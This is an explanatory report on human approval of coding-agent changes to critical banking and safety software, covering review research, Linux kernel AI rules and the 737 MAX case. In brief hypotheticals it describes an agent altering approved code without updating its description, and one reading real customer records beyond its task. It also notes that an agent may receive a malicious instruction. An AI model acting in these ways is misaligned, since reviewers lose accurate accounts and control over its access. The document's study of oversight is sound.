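# Human oversight and sign-off for AI-generated changes to safety- and finance-critical software

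## Critical software and how AI-written changes reach it

Critical software is software whose failure can cause injury or death, a large financial loss, or false accounts. Engineers call it safety-critical when people can be hurt. Examples are the flight control function that converts a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces, and the insulin pump program that calculates the next dose. Finance-critical software moves money or records it. One example is a payment ledger, which records every transfer and the resulting account balances. An error there can pay the wrong person or misstate a bank's accounts. Another example is the check that stops a trading system from sending orders above a set limit.

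Engineers keep changing such software for as long as it is in use, to fix faults, add functions or meet new rules. They propose each change as a set of related edits. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these edits, but coding agents now write many of them. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (all of a product's source code), edits it, runs commands and tests, and submits the result. A person usually has to approve a change before it takes effect. Approval, or sign-off, is a named person's recorded decision that a change may proceed.

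Approval is supposed to contribute to assurance, which is confidence, backed by evidence, that software does what it must and avoids what it must not do. Much of that evidence comes from verification, the process of checking that software meets its stated requirements through review, testing, analysis or mathematical proof. How much a person's approval adds depends partly on what has happened to the change before they see it.

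### From request to deployment

Suppose a bank charges €2 for a transfer abroad, and customers object that they lose the fee even when the receiving bank sends the money back. A product manager writes a one-line request to refund the fee on returned transfers. Traditionally, a developer would have asked whether a transfer counts as returned if the customer cancelled it, and what should happen if the receiving bank returns only part of the money. Now the developer can give the request to a coding agent almost unchanged, and the agent can start work immediately.

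The answers to such questions belong in the specification, which states what the software must do and which others later use to verify it. An analyst or developer used to write it out case by case. Bulda and Degtiarenko (2026), in *Safeguarding Operational Resilience in the Era of AI-assisted Coding*, warn that informal requests in everyday language may gradually replace whole specification documents. They point out that developers bring much unwritten knowledge about their organisation to any task, and that a short prompt leaves most of it out. Both work for Exactpro, a firm that sells software testing, so they have an interest in the warning, but the ledger example shows how the problem can arise. If nobody has written down whether a cancelled transfer counts as a returned one, the agent has to decide, and its choice may appear only in the code.

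The next stage is coding. Without an agent, a developer would spend hours reading the ledger's code to find where it charges fees and what else depends on them, and would come to understand that part of the system. An agent searches the code, picks the files to edit and writes the edits. It may also add outside components. The developer can ask the agent how the existing code works instead of reading it. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (Acharya, 2025) describes this as one of the main attractions of AI tools.

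Then the change needs tests, small programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected result. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the output is correct. For the ledger, it might be a line in the specification stating that a returned €100 transfer puts €102 back in the account. Developers wrote some tests themselves, and on critical software separate testers often wrote more from the specification. A coding agent can do this step in a loop, which Acharya describes as generating code, running the tests, detecting failures and adjusting the code until the tests pass. The agent then stops, even if the tests didn't cover the cases that matter to the bank.

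The finished change goes to reviewers as a pull request, which contains the edits and a written description, before anyone merges it into the shared code. Reviewers see the edits as a diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. The developer used to write the description from memory of the work, but agents now open pull requests and write the descriptions too. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) lists this among the tasks that agents have taken over, along with selecting components, interpreting test failures and changing the machines and services on which software runs.

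At the approval step, one of the author's colleagues would read the diff, ask questions, perhaps require corrections, and sign off. A person generally still does this, but it may be the same person who instructed the agent. In the sample record that Kainan and Hershman use to illustrate their proposals, the same user is listed as both the change's accountable owner and its reviewer.

Merging adds the approved change to the shared code. Many teams protect the main copy of that code with an automatic gate that blocks the merge until a required review or check has passed. The gate works the same way for agents' and people's changes. Critical software often goes through further testing between merge and deployment. Deployment then puts the new version into use, on the bank's servers in this case, or in vehicles if the product is a car. Operations staff used to prepare and run this step, but agents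 can now do parts of it where an organisation gives them access.

### How much code AI writes

The best-known figure for how much code AI writes comes from Google. In *Cloud Next ‘26* (April 2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai did not explain how Google measures this share. Writers were still citing the April figure in October 2026.

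Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published a somewhat later and higher figure. Its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. A widely shared post misstated the figure as 80% of Anthropic's engineers having "moved to agents". State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected the post, explaining that the percentage refers to code rather than engineers.

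Mary Barra, chief executive of General Motors, said on the company's first-quarter earnings call that AI generates nearly 90% of the code its autonomy team writes. General Motors' *GM releases 2026 first-quarter results, declares quarterly dividend* (2026) dates the call to 28 April. The team's software is safety-critical, as it is building a version of Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system, that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. South (2026) notes in *GM's CEO* that the figure covers one team, not all of GM's software, and that the code is for a 2028 launch, so it is not yet in customers' cars. GM runs the system through a simulation of roughly 100 years of human driving every day and has begun supervised road tests in California and Michigan. Barra's percentage does not show how closely anyone reads the code, and Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code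 Is AI-Generated* (2026) only expresses the hope that qualified people review all of it.

Banks differ over who should have AI coding tools. Goldman Sachs had encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, but by November 2026 it was restricting the tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). The bank cited productivity and risk management. The Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit under their names.

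Surveys across many employers have found lower shares. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 (JetBrains, *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). It found that AI generated 47% of new code and that 90% of developers used coding agents every week (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Bulda and Degtiarenko cite a survey of 200 technology leaders by the software company CloudBees, which put the share "generated or assisted" at 61%.

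These numbers are not comparable enough to rank or to plot as a trend. Google's covers all its new code, Anthropic's covers the code merged in one month, and GM's covers one team's output. The survey figures reflect what people believe about their own or their company's work. Some figures count only code that AI generated, while others also count code it assisted with, which is a much looser test. Suppose a 1,000-line change has 800 lines of tests, all written by an agent, and 200 lines of working code, half written by the agent and half by a developer. AI's share is 90% of all lines, 50% if tests are excluded, and 100% if every line in an AI-assisted change counts. Several of the companies also sell AI coding tools, and a high number helps promote them.

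These percentages count a line in a braking routine the same as a line in an internal web page, and only GM's clearly concerns safety-critical work. Still, they leave little doubt that AI-written code is becoming more common. Using a different kind of count, Anthropic (2026) reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, has more than doubled since late 2025.

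### How an AI author differs from a human one

The most obvious difference is volume. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, said he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude (Fortune, 2026). Twenty-seven in an eight-hour day would be about one every 18 minutes. Anthropic's engineers as a group shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though The Decoder (2026) cautions that the real productivity gain is unclear.

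The best evidence on how AI-written code affects review comes from two Harvard economists. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined 300 million work events, such as code submissions and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, the economists could compare changes at firms after adoption with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted them. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry through to finished software because code review became the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is stronger evidence than surveys because it comes from records of what people did. The records do not show how many faults reviewers missed, and large changes are hard to review for other reasons too.

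AI-written code also tends to look right. An assistant trained on vast amounts of code, with the surrounding files in view, can match a project's names and conventions so well that the developer hardly needs to edit the result. Acharya sees this as a temptation to accept code that nobody has thought through. When a person writes clumsy code, a reviewer can take it as a sign that the author didn't fully understand the problem, but fluent code can be faulty without any such sign. Suppose the receiving bank's system sends the same return message twice after a network failure, and the new ledger code refunds the fee twice because it doesn't check for duplicates. Every line may read well, so a reviewer has to think of the missing check unprompted.

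In the CloudBees survey, 92% of the technology leaders expressed confidence in AI-generated code, while 81% reported a rise in production problems linked to it. This suggests that confidence is a poor guide to how the code behaves in use, though it does not prove that the confidence is misplaced, because more code will produce more problems even if its quality holds steady. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by Acharya, follows a stricter rule of not committing code that he could not explain.

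Tests offer less protection when their author also wrote the code. Suppose the agent took "returned transfers" to include those the customer cancelled, while the bank meant to keep the fee on cancellations. The agent then writes code that refunds the fee in both cases and a test that checks for both refunds. The test passes despite the mistake. Human developers who test their own work can make the same mistake, which is why critical projects value independence, meaning that whoever checks the software is separate from whoever produced it and less likely to share their errors. A coding agent can remove that separation without anyone deciding to, since it produces code and tests in one session from one reading of the request. Separate testers can restore it only if they have something to test against, and without a formal specification, as Bulda and Degtiarenko observe, they have no test oracle.

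Finally, ordinary controls assume that reviewers and auditors can question the author of a change, even a year later. Kainan and Hershman argue that an agent cannot fill this role, because nobody is left to question once its session ends. Running the same request again does not recover the reasoning, since the agent may take a different path. The diff also doesn't show which model and tools produced the edits, or whether the agent received a malicious instruction. The software around the agent often keeps a transcript, but a transcript that isn't linked to the change is hard to find and easy to ignore. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a vendor of software-delivery tools, and the signed session records they propose suit its business, but the gap they describe is real. Deutsche Bank's rule fills part of it by making a developer answerable. That developer can say what they asked the agent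 to do, but may not know why the ledger code treats a cancelled transfer as a returned one.

A bank or carmaker that relies on people to approve such changes therefore needs to work out what a person certifies by approving a change, and how much a reviewer can know about it from the diff, the description and the agent's own explanation. It also needs to work out what other evidence critical software needs before it goes into use, and who is responsible if an approved change injures someone or loses their money.

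## What a human approval certifies

Suppose a reviewer at the bank approves the change that refunds the fee on returned transfers. The record shows her name, the time and the word "approved". An auditor reading it a year later could take the approval to mean that the code works, that it follows the bank's policy on cancelled transfers, or merely that a second person looked at it. To find out which, the auditor has to establish what the reviewer claimed, what evidence she had, whether she had the competence and authority to make the claim, and what happens if the claim is false.

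If the bank has never written down what its approvals mean, a reviewer may approve a change to say only "I read the diff and saw no faults." Everyone after her may take the approval as a much broader claim about how the software will behave, such as "Each customer will get the right refund, once," and rely on it.

Reading the diff is enough to support the narrow claim, but to support the broad one, the reviewer would also need the specification, the results of tests based on it, and some knowledge of how other banks send return messages. If she saw only the diff and the agent's description, her approval gives little reason to believe that the ledger handles duplicate messages correctly, even if it does.

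Competence is the ability to judge that evidence, while authority is the right to decide on the organisation's behalf. People often have one without the other. A head of payments may have the right to release the change but be unable to read it. A junior developer may see the fault but have no power to stop the release.

How far other people can rely on an approval depends partly on what happens to the approver if it is wrong. An approver who could lose a professional licence has a stronger reason to check the change, or to refuse to approve it, than one who will never hear about it again.

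### Approving code, authorising deployment and accepting risk

People use the word "approval" for decisions that need different evidence and often different approvers. Approving code means accepting it into the shared codebase, and the reviewer mainly checks whether the changes meet the specification without breaking anything else.

Authorising deployment means deciding that a particular version may go into use at a particular time. The bank's release manager needs to know whether this is the version the testers tested, whether staff can undo it quickly, and who will monitor it when it goes live. Even a sound change may be a bad one to deploy on the last working day of the month, when many customers are paid and payment volumes are high.

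Accepting residual risk means deciding to live with what could still go wrong after all the checks. Suppose the ledger recognises duplicate return messages by storing their reference numbers for 30 days. A duplicate that arrives on day 31 would trigger a second €2 refund. If that happens 50 times a year, the bank loses €100, and the head of payments can reasonably accept it. If the same gap caused the ledger to return the transfer itself twice, at an average of €2,000, those 50 cases would cost €100,000. A code reviewer can point out the 30-day limit, but how much the bank should be prepared to lose is a business decision. Under US military rules, a programme manager may accept a medium safety risk, but a high one needs the agreement of a senior acquisition executive.

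Some companies deploy every change automatically as soon as it enters the shared code. Anyone who approves a change there also approves its release, though they may have considered only the code.

### Four forms of approval compared

The Linux kernel project is a useful case because it defines its approvals in writing. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to the maintainers of each part of the kernel. The maintainers pass them on towards Linus Torvalds, who has the final say. *Submitting patches*, part of the kernel documentation, defines the tags, or short lines of text, that people add to a patch along the way. The table compares two of these tags with an ordinary pull request approval on GitHub and with the seal that a licensed engineer in the United States puts on technical plans, such as those for a bridge.

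| Form | What the person states | Evidence expected | Who may give it | If the statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-off-by (Linux) | They have the right to submit the patch under its open-source licence | Knowledge of where the patch came from | Anyone who helped write or forward it, under a known identity | No set penalty, but the name stays on a public record |
| Reviewed-by (Linux) | The patch is worthwhile and has no known issues that argue against it, with no warranty that it works | A technical review, with satisfactory answers to any concerns | Any reviewer who has done the work | No set penalty, but the reviewer's reputation may suffer |
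| Pull request approval (GitHub) | The project may merge the change | None, unless the organisation sets its own rules | Anyone whom the project allows to approve | Depends on the employer or project |
| Professional engineer's seal | The engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work | Direct control and personal supervision of the work | A licensed engineer | Professional misconduct, and possible legal liability |

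A person who adds a Signed-off-by line to a patch certifies the Developer's Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement that mostly concerns copyright. The person states that they created the patch at least in part, that it builds on work with a suitable licence, or that they received it from someone who certified it and have not altered it. The DCO does not cover whether the code works. Everyone who forwards the patch also adds a line, so four sign-offs do not amount to four reviews and may come from one author and three people who passed the patch along.

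With a Reviewed-by tag, the reviewer states that they have carried out a technical review and believe the patch to be "free of known issues which would argue against its inclusion", but they make no "warranties or guarantees that it will achieve its stated purpose". A reviewer can honestly sign this without such a guarantee, because reading code cannot show that it will work in every situation. A reviewer who overlooked the double refund would still be telling the truth. Kernel developers use other tags for other claims. Tested-by means that a named person tested the patch in some environment. Acked-by records acceptance, often by a maintainer, and may cover only the part that affects that maintainer's code.

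To approve a pull request on GitHub, a reviewer selects "Approve" and can add a comment, but does not have to state what they read, ran or understood. An approval after two hours of study can leave the same record as one after ten seconds. A bank or carmaker can give an approval a stricter meaning, but only if it writes that meaning down and reviewers know it.

The engineer's seal differs from the other three because it depends on the engineer's part in producing the work. *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, uses a US model law's definition of responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of the engineering work. The society expects the engineer to take an active part "from conception to completion" and to make the engineering decisions personally or through people under their direction and control. The Alabama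 Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work and requires the engineer to have made decisions on "technical matters of policy and design". In North Carolina, the engineer must have "full professional knowledge" of the work, according to the state licensing board's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (NCBELS, 2024). Rule 56.1101 of the North Carolina Administrative Code makes it misconduct to seal another person's work without having been in responsible charge of it.

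Most software is released without an engineer's seal, but the test is still useful. Suppose an engineer receives a finished 1,000-line change from a coding agent. She could read it thoroughly and still fail the test, because she made none of the design decisions. She would have a better case if she had written the specification, decided how the ledger should treat cancelled transfers, and directed the agent's work throughout. None of these definitions mentions AI, so a licensing board would have to decide whether directing an agent counts as supervision. North Carolina's board has removed the word "employee" from its rule, which at least puts less emphasis on whom the engineer employs and more on what the engineer knows and controls.

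### How the rules treat AI authorship

At their 2025 summit, Linux kernel maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Written rules followed with Linux 7.0. The current version, *AI Coding Assistants* in the kernel documentation, forbids AI agents from adding Signed-off-by tags because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). An assistant that finds a bug may write the fix, but a person must submit it. The submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

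The duty to review goes beyond the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which does not require a signer to have reviewed anything. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* goes further still and expects submitters "to understand and to be able to defend everything" they submit. Under the guidelines, those who cannot should not submit the patch, and maintainers may reject such patches without a detailed review.

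The DCO suits AI-written code less well. One of its options requires the signer to have created the contribution "in whole or in part", and someone who typed a two-line prompt may not have done so. Another covers a patch from "some other person" who certified it, but an agent cannot certify a patch. The guidelines treat the DCO as covering tool-generated work but do not specify how much a person must contribute.

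The project has been less successful at getting people to disclose their use of AI. Its rules originally asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI model. In July 2026 the kernel developer Christian Brauner proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names were free advertising. In *coding-assistants*, Corbet (2026) posted the proposal for discussion and noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the forthcoming Linux 7.3 had the tag by October, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors did not know about the tag, and others left it out deliberately.

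The Linux kernel maintainers decided at their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026 to drop the requirement to tag AI-generated code. The kernel documentation still included the requirement in September, but the November version does not. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), somewhat overstates the change. The guidelines on tool-generated content ask contributors to disclose which tools they used and for which parts, and Linuxiac reports that the proposal left those guidelines alone. Without a reliable tag, a reviewer often cannot tell whether a person or an agent worked out the logic of a patch, so the rules depend heavily on the submitter's understanding and responsibility.

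A patch series from Torvalds that month still needed review by others, although he was willing to take responsibility for it. According to Slashdot, Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the performance measurements himself. Few people have more competence or authority over kernel code than Torvalds, yet other reviewers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations happen in a particular order. This is one case, and kernel reviewers find such faults in human-written patches too.

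Other open-source projects also put the main duty on the submitter. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 popular GitHub projects in May 2026 and found 118 with rules on AI use by contributors. Of these, 92 allowed AI-assisted contributions and 26 discouraged them. Sixty required disclosure, and 88 required a "human in the loop", meaning a person must take part in the contribution and oversee what the AI produces.

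The projects expect different things of that person. Storybook, a tool for building user interfaces, expects a real person behind every pull request. Selenium, which tests websites, requires contributors to read, review and understand all AI-assisted output before asking anyone else to review it. Docusaurus, a website builder, expects them to be able to explain every line. Ghostty, a terminal program, requires them to be able to explain, without help from AI tools, what their changes do and how these interact with the rest of the system. Streamlit, a tool for building data applications, holds the contributor responsible for correctness, testing and maintainability. Maintainers can test understanding by asking questions, but they can't easily confirm that someone read all the output.

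In these examples, the human in the loop is the person submitting the code. Approval by a second person is a separate matter. In the Python project uv, contributors are responsible for what they publish, and maintainers are responsible for what they merge and release. Hora and Robbes counted written rules but did not measure whether contributors followed them, and the kernel's experience with its tag gives reason to doubt that they do. The 88 projects are under 9% of the sample, and the study did not cover the private codebases of banks or carmakers.

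### The Boeing 737 MAX

Even a competent approver with full legal authority can approve something different from what goes into use. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a flight control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

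Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In early briefings, Boeing presented it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, as a modification of an existing system. *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 Aircraft* (US Department of Transportation inspector general, 2020) reports that the FAA's engineers therefore gave it no special attention. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could act in much more ordinary flight, and roughly quadrupled the limit, to 2.5 degrees.

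The inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents that detailed this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general's office that they did not. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that, within hours of approving the redesign internally, Boeing asked the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, and it certified the aircraft in March 2017. The officials who had agreed to this omission learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

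The officials had the authority to decide, and nothing in these findings suggests that they couldn't understand a 2.5-degree limit. But their evidence described an earlier version of MCAS, so their approval could cover only that version, although airlines and pilots took it to cover the one on the aircraft. Colleagues in flight testing knew more, but that knowledge did not reach the officials. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, also found that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Even a diligent reader would have had to piece it together.

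The crashes had other causes too. The inquiries also criticised Boeing's reliance on one sensor, its assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, and the FAA's delegation of checks to Boeing's own employees, which raises the question of independence that aviation standards address. But software in any project can change after it is approved, and a coding agent can change it in minutes. Suppose the reviewer at the bank approves the ledger change, and a test then fails before the merge. The agent fixes the failure by extending the refund to cancelled transfers but doesn't update the description, so the reviewer's approval is now attached to code she has never seen.

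Some projects guard against approvals that no longer match the code. Under the Linux kernel's documented rules, authors should remove Reviewed-by and Tested-by tags if a patch has changed substantially since the review. GitHub can automatically cancel approvals when someone pushes new edits, but a team has to turn that setting on. Neither measure helps if the description of the change was wrong from the start.

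### Approval without understanding

A coding agent can produce a change that neither the developer who requested it nor the colleague who approved it understands. On a strict view, such an approval certifies nothing, because the approver has no evidence about what the code does beyond what the agent and its tests supplied. The kernel's guidelines against submitting what one cannot defend are close to this view, and an engineer who sealed plans without understanding them could face a misconduct charge. An uninformed approval may also do harm, because colleagues who see it may skip checks they would otherwise have made.

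One can still argue that the approval establishes ownership and authority. It shows that someone with the right to decide did so, and it identifies who must act when something goes wrong. If the ledger starts paying double refunds overnight, the bank already knows who can order the change withdrawn. The owner doesn't need to have understood the code for this to work, just as a kernel maintainer can truthfully certify where a patch came from without following every line. Deutsche Bank's rule that developers answer for the code they commit works the same way. A person who expects to answer for a change may also refuse to approve it.

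This reply is right about ownership, but knowing who owns a change is not evidence that the software works. Naming an owner makes a double refund less likely only if it leads the owner to check the change or have someone else check it. An owner with 27 pull requests to approve in a day may have no realistic chance of doing either. Whether it is then fair to blame them is a question of liability as much as of engineering.

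The strict view can require too much understanding. Linuxiac reports that when another developer argued for clear expectations about AI use, Torvalds replied sarcastically that the project should also ban compilers, the programs that turn source code into processor instructions. Hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, so the comparison shows that people can reasonably rely on code they have not read if they have other good evidence about it. The comparison has limits, because a compiler translates what a programmer has written according to the rules of the programming language, while an agent may also decide what the software should do.

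The head of payments at the bank could therefore approve the ledger change without reading the code, provided she understood the refund policy and saw the results of tests that someone other than the agent had based on that policy. She could then truthfully state that she has the authority to release this version, that it passed those tests, and that she will answer for the outcome. Without the test results, she could still attest to her authority and responsibility, but the record should not imply that she knows whether the refunds are correct.

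## What human reviewers find in large changes

The head of payments could rely on test results, but the colleague who approves the code usually relies on reading the diff. For the ledger change, the diff might show 40 new lines that refund the fee, with a few unchanged lines around them. The reviewer has to work out what the system did before, what it will now do for each kind of transfer, and which other programs depend on the old behaviour. Suppose the program that prepares monthly statements works correctly only if the bank never refunds a fee. The agent did not edit that program, so it isn't in the diff, and the reviewer will notice the conflict only if she knows about the program or looks for it.

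Understanding a change was the hard part of review long before coding agents. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Developers reviewed code mainly to find defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than expected, and also spread knowledge around the team and produced alternative solutions. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that understanding the code and the change is the key part of reviewing, and that the tools of the time did not meet most of developers' needs for understanding them.

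The effort needed to understand a change can grow faster than its length, because edits can affect one another. A change that edits 10 functions contains 45 pairs of edited functions, while one that edits 100 contains 4,950. In most pairs the two functions are unrelated, but the reviewer has to know the code well enough to rule those pairs out.

### Inspection research before coding agents

Research on reading code to find errors goes back to IBM in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described formal inspections, in which participants with defined roles check a design or program and record the types of error they find. *Inspect Code* (Yoakum, 2019) gives Fagan's main figures. Inspection accounted for up to 82% of all errors found, took about 15% of development resources and reduced total development cost by 25 to 30%. The 82% does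 not account for errors that everyone missed.

The usual advice on review speed comes from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers reviewed every change to the company's MeetingPlace conferencing software, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers logged far fewer defects per thousand lines in reviews of more than 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. It suggests that a reviewer who covers more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, so many must have exceeded the recommended size.

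The Cisco figures are useful rules of thumb, but the evidence for them is weaker than their frequent repetition suggests. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool Cisco used, produced the analysis. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study could not measure what share the reviewers found. Large changes may also contain more routine code with fewer defects. The time limit comes partly from combining the other two limits and partly from the general observation that concentration fades.

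The number of defects found is also a poor measure of how many failures a review prevented. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. Three-quarters of them did not affect the software's visible behavior. Fixing them made the code easier to understand and modify, which matters for a ledger that the bank will keep for decades. But a reviewer could leave 20 sensible comments about names and structure and still miss the double refund.

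*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Destefanis and colleagues, who found that agents' larger pull requests were less likely to be merged and met more friction in review, whichever agent wrote them. This does not show that reviewers found the faults in the larger changes. Ehsani and colleagues studied rejected agent pull requests and found that one of the main reasons for rejection was that reviewers abandoned them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

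### What developers report

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code.

Wu and colleagues also asked about the approvals an agent may request partway through a task, to run a command, read a file or connect to an outside service. The effects of these actions may never appear in the diff. An agent working on the ledger could read real customers' records while looking for test data, and the 40 lines it submitted would look the same as if it hadn't.

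About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of this group, 61% still often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all respondents, 21% often skipped close review when approving requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, and 36% often skipped it when approving access to the internet or connected tools.

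The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven types of request. The survey does not explain why. Some may run their agents in closed test environments where a bad command can do little damage. The category was also broad, as it included systems whose failure could cause "operational harm". Among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Most of that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

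The respondents are not a representative sample of developers. Wu and colleagues recruited them mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions and discarded 251 of the others because the person finished too quickly. Respondents also described their habits from memory, and some may remember being more careful than they were.

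Developers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with those written by people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matching questions about both. One question described a change with a part that was probably not wrong but that the reviewer could not verify in the time available. The table gives the answers to this question and to those on initial trust and on what most often counts as enough evidence for approval.

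| Respondent's answer | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves once they can reason through all critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves despite the remaining doubt, and documents it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Blocks the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

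Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests, but they were describing what they would do, and Rahman and colleagues did not observe their reviews. Matching questions about human and AI authors may also have encouraged contrasting answers, although every question let respondents report no difference. The researchers recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn and could not calculate an overall response rate, so people with strong views about AI-written code may be overrepresented.

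*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers work. The developers found agent-generated code hard to review, and some coped by treating passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, under a quarter of respondents said that tests were what usually satisfied them about an AI-authored change. The two studies covered different people, but a developer with a deadline may behave more like those interviewed.

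### Experiments with AI labels

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers accept less code when it is labelled as AI-written, as their stated distrust would predict. Each of the 385 developers in the study reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to the code. Some participants saw complex code and others simple code. The revision was labelled "human" or "AI" and was either correct or incorrect. Because the researchers knew which revisions were wrong, they could count reviewers' mistakes, which isn't possible with a survey.

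The label had no statistically clear effect on participants' decisions, but complexity did. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, whichever label it carried.

The experiment could have missed a small effect of labels. Participants judged one suggested revision, a much smaller task than reviewing a 1,000-line pull request. Singh and colleagues also varied the complexity of the code, not the length of the change. Still, large changes are often complex, and the experiment is the best direct evidence that difficulty makes reviewers accept wrong code.

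Smaller studies suggest that a label can change how people check code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the 28 participants in a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024) could not reliably recognise machine-generated code without help. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the same study, participants did more of some kinds of checking and performed better when told that an AI model had written the code. They were repairing code, whereas participants in the larger experiment only had to accept or reject it. A tag such as the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" may therefore prompt some extra checking, but there is little reason to expect it alone to stop a reviewer from accepting a complicated mistake.

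### What happens to agents' changes on GitHub

Public records show what reviewers did, but rarely whether they were right. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found that 61.4% had received no review. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes pull requests that were never merged, and projects differ in how much they review. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 28.9% of the agent-written ones received no review, compared with 34.5% of the human-written ones.

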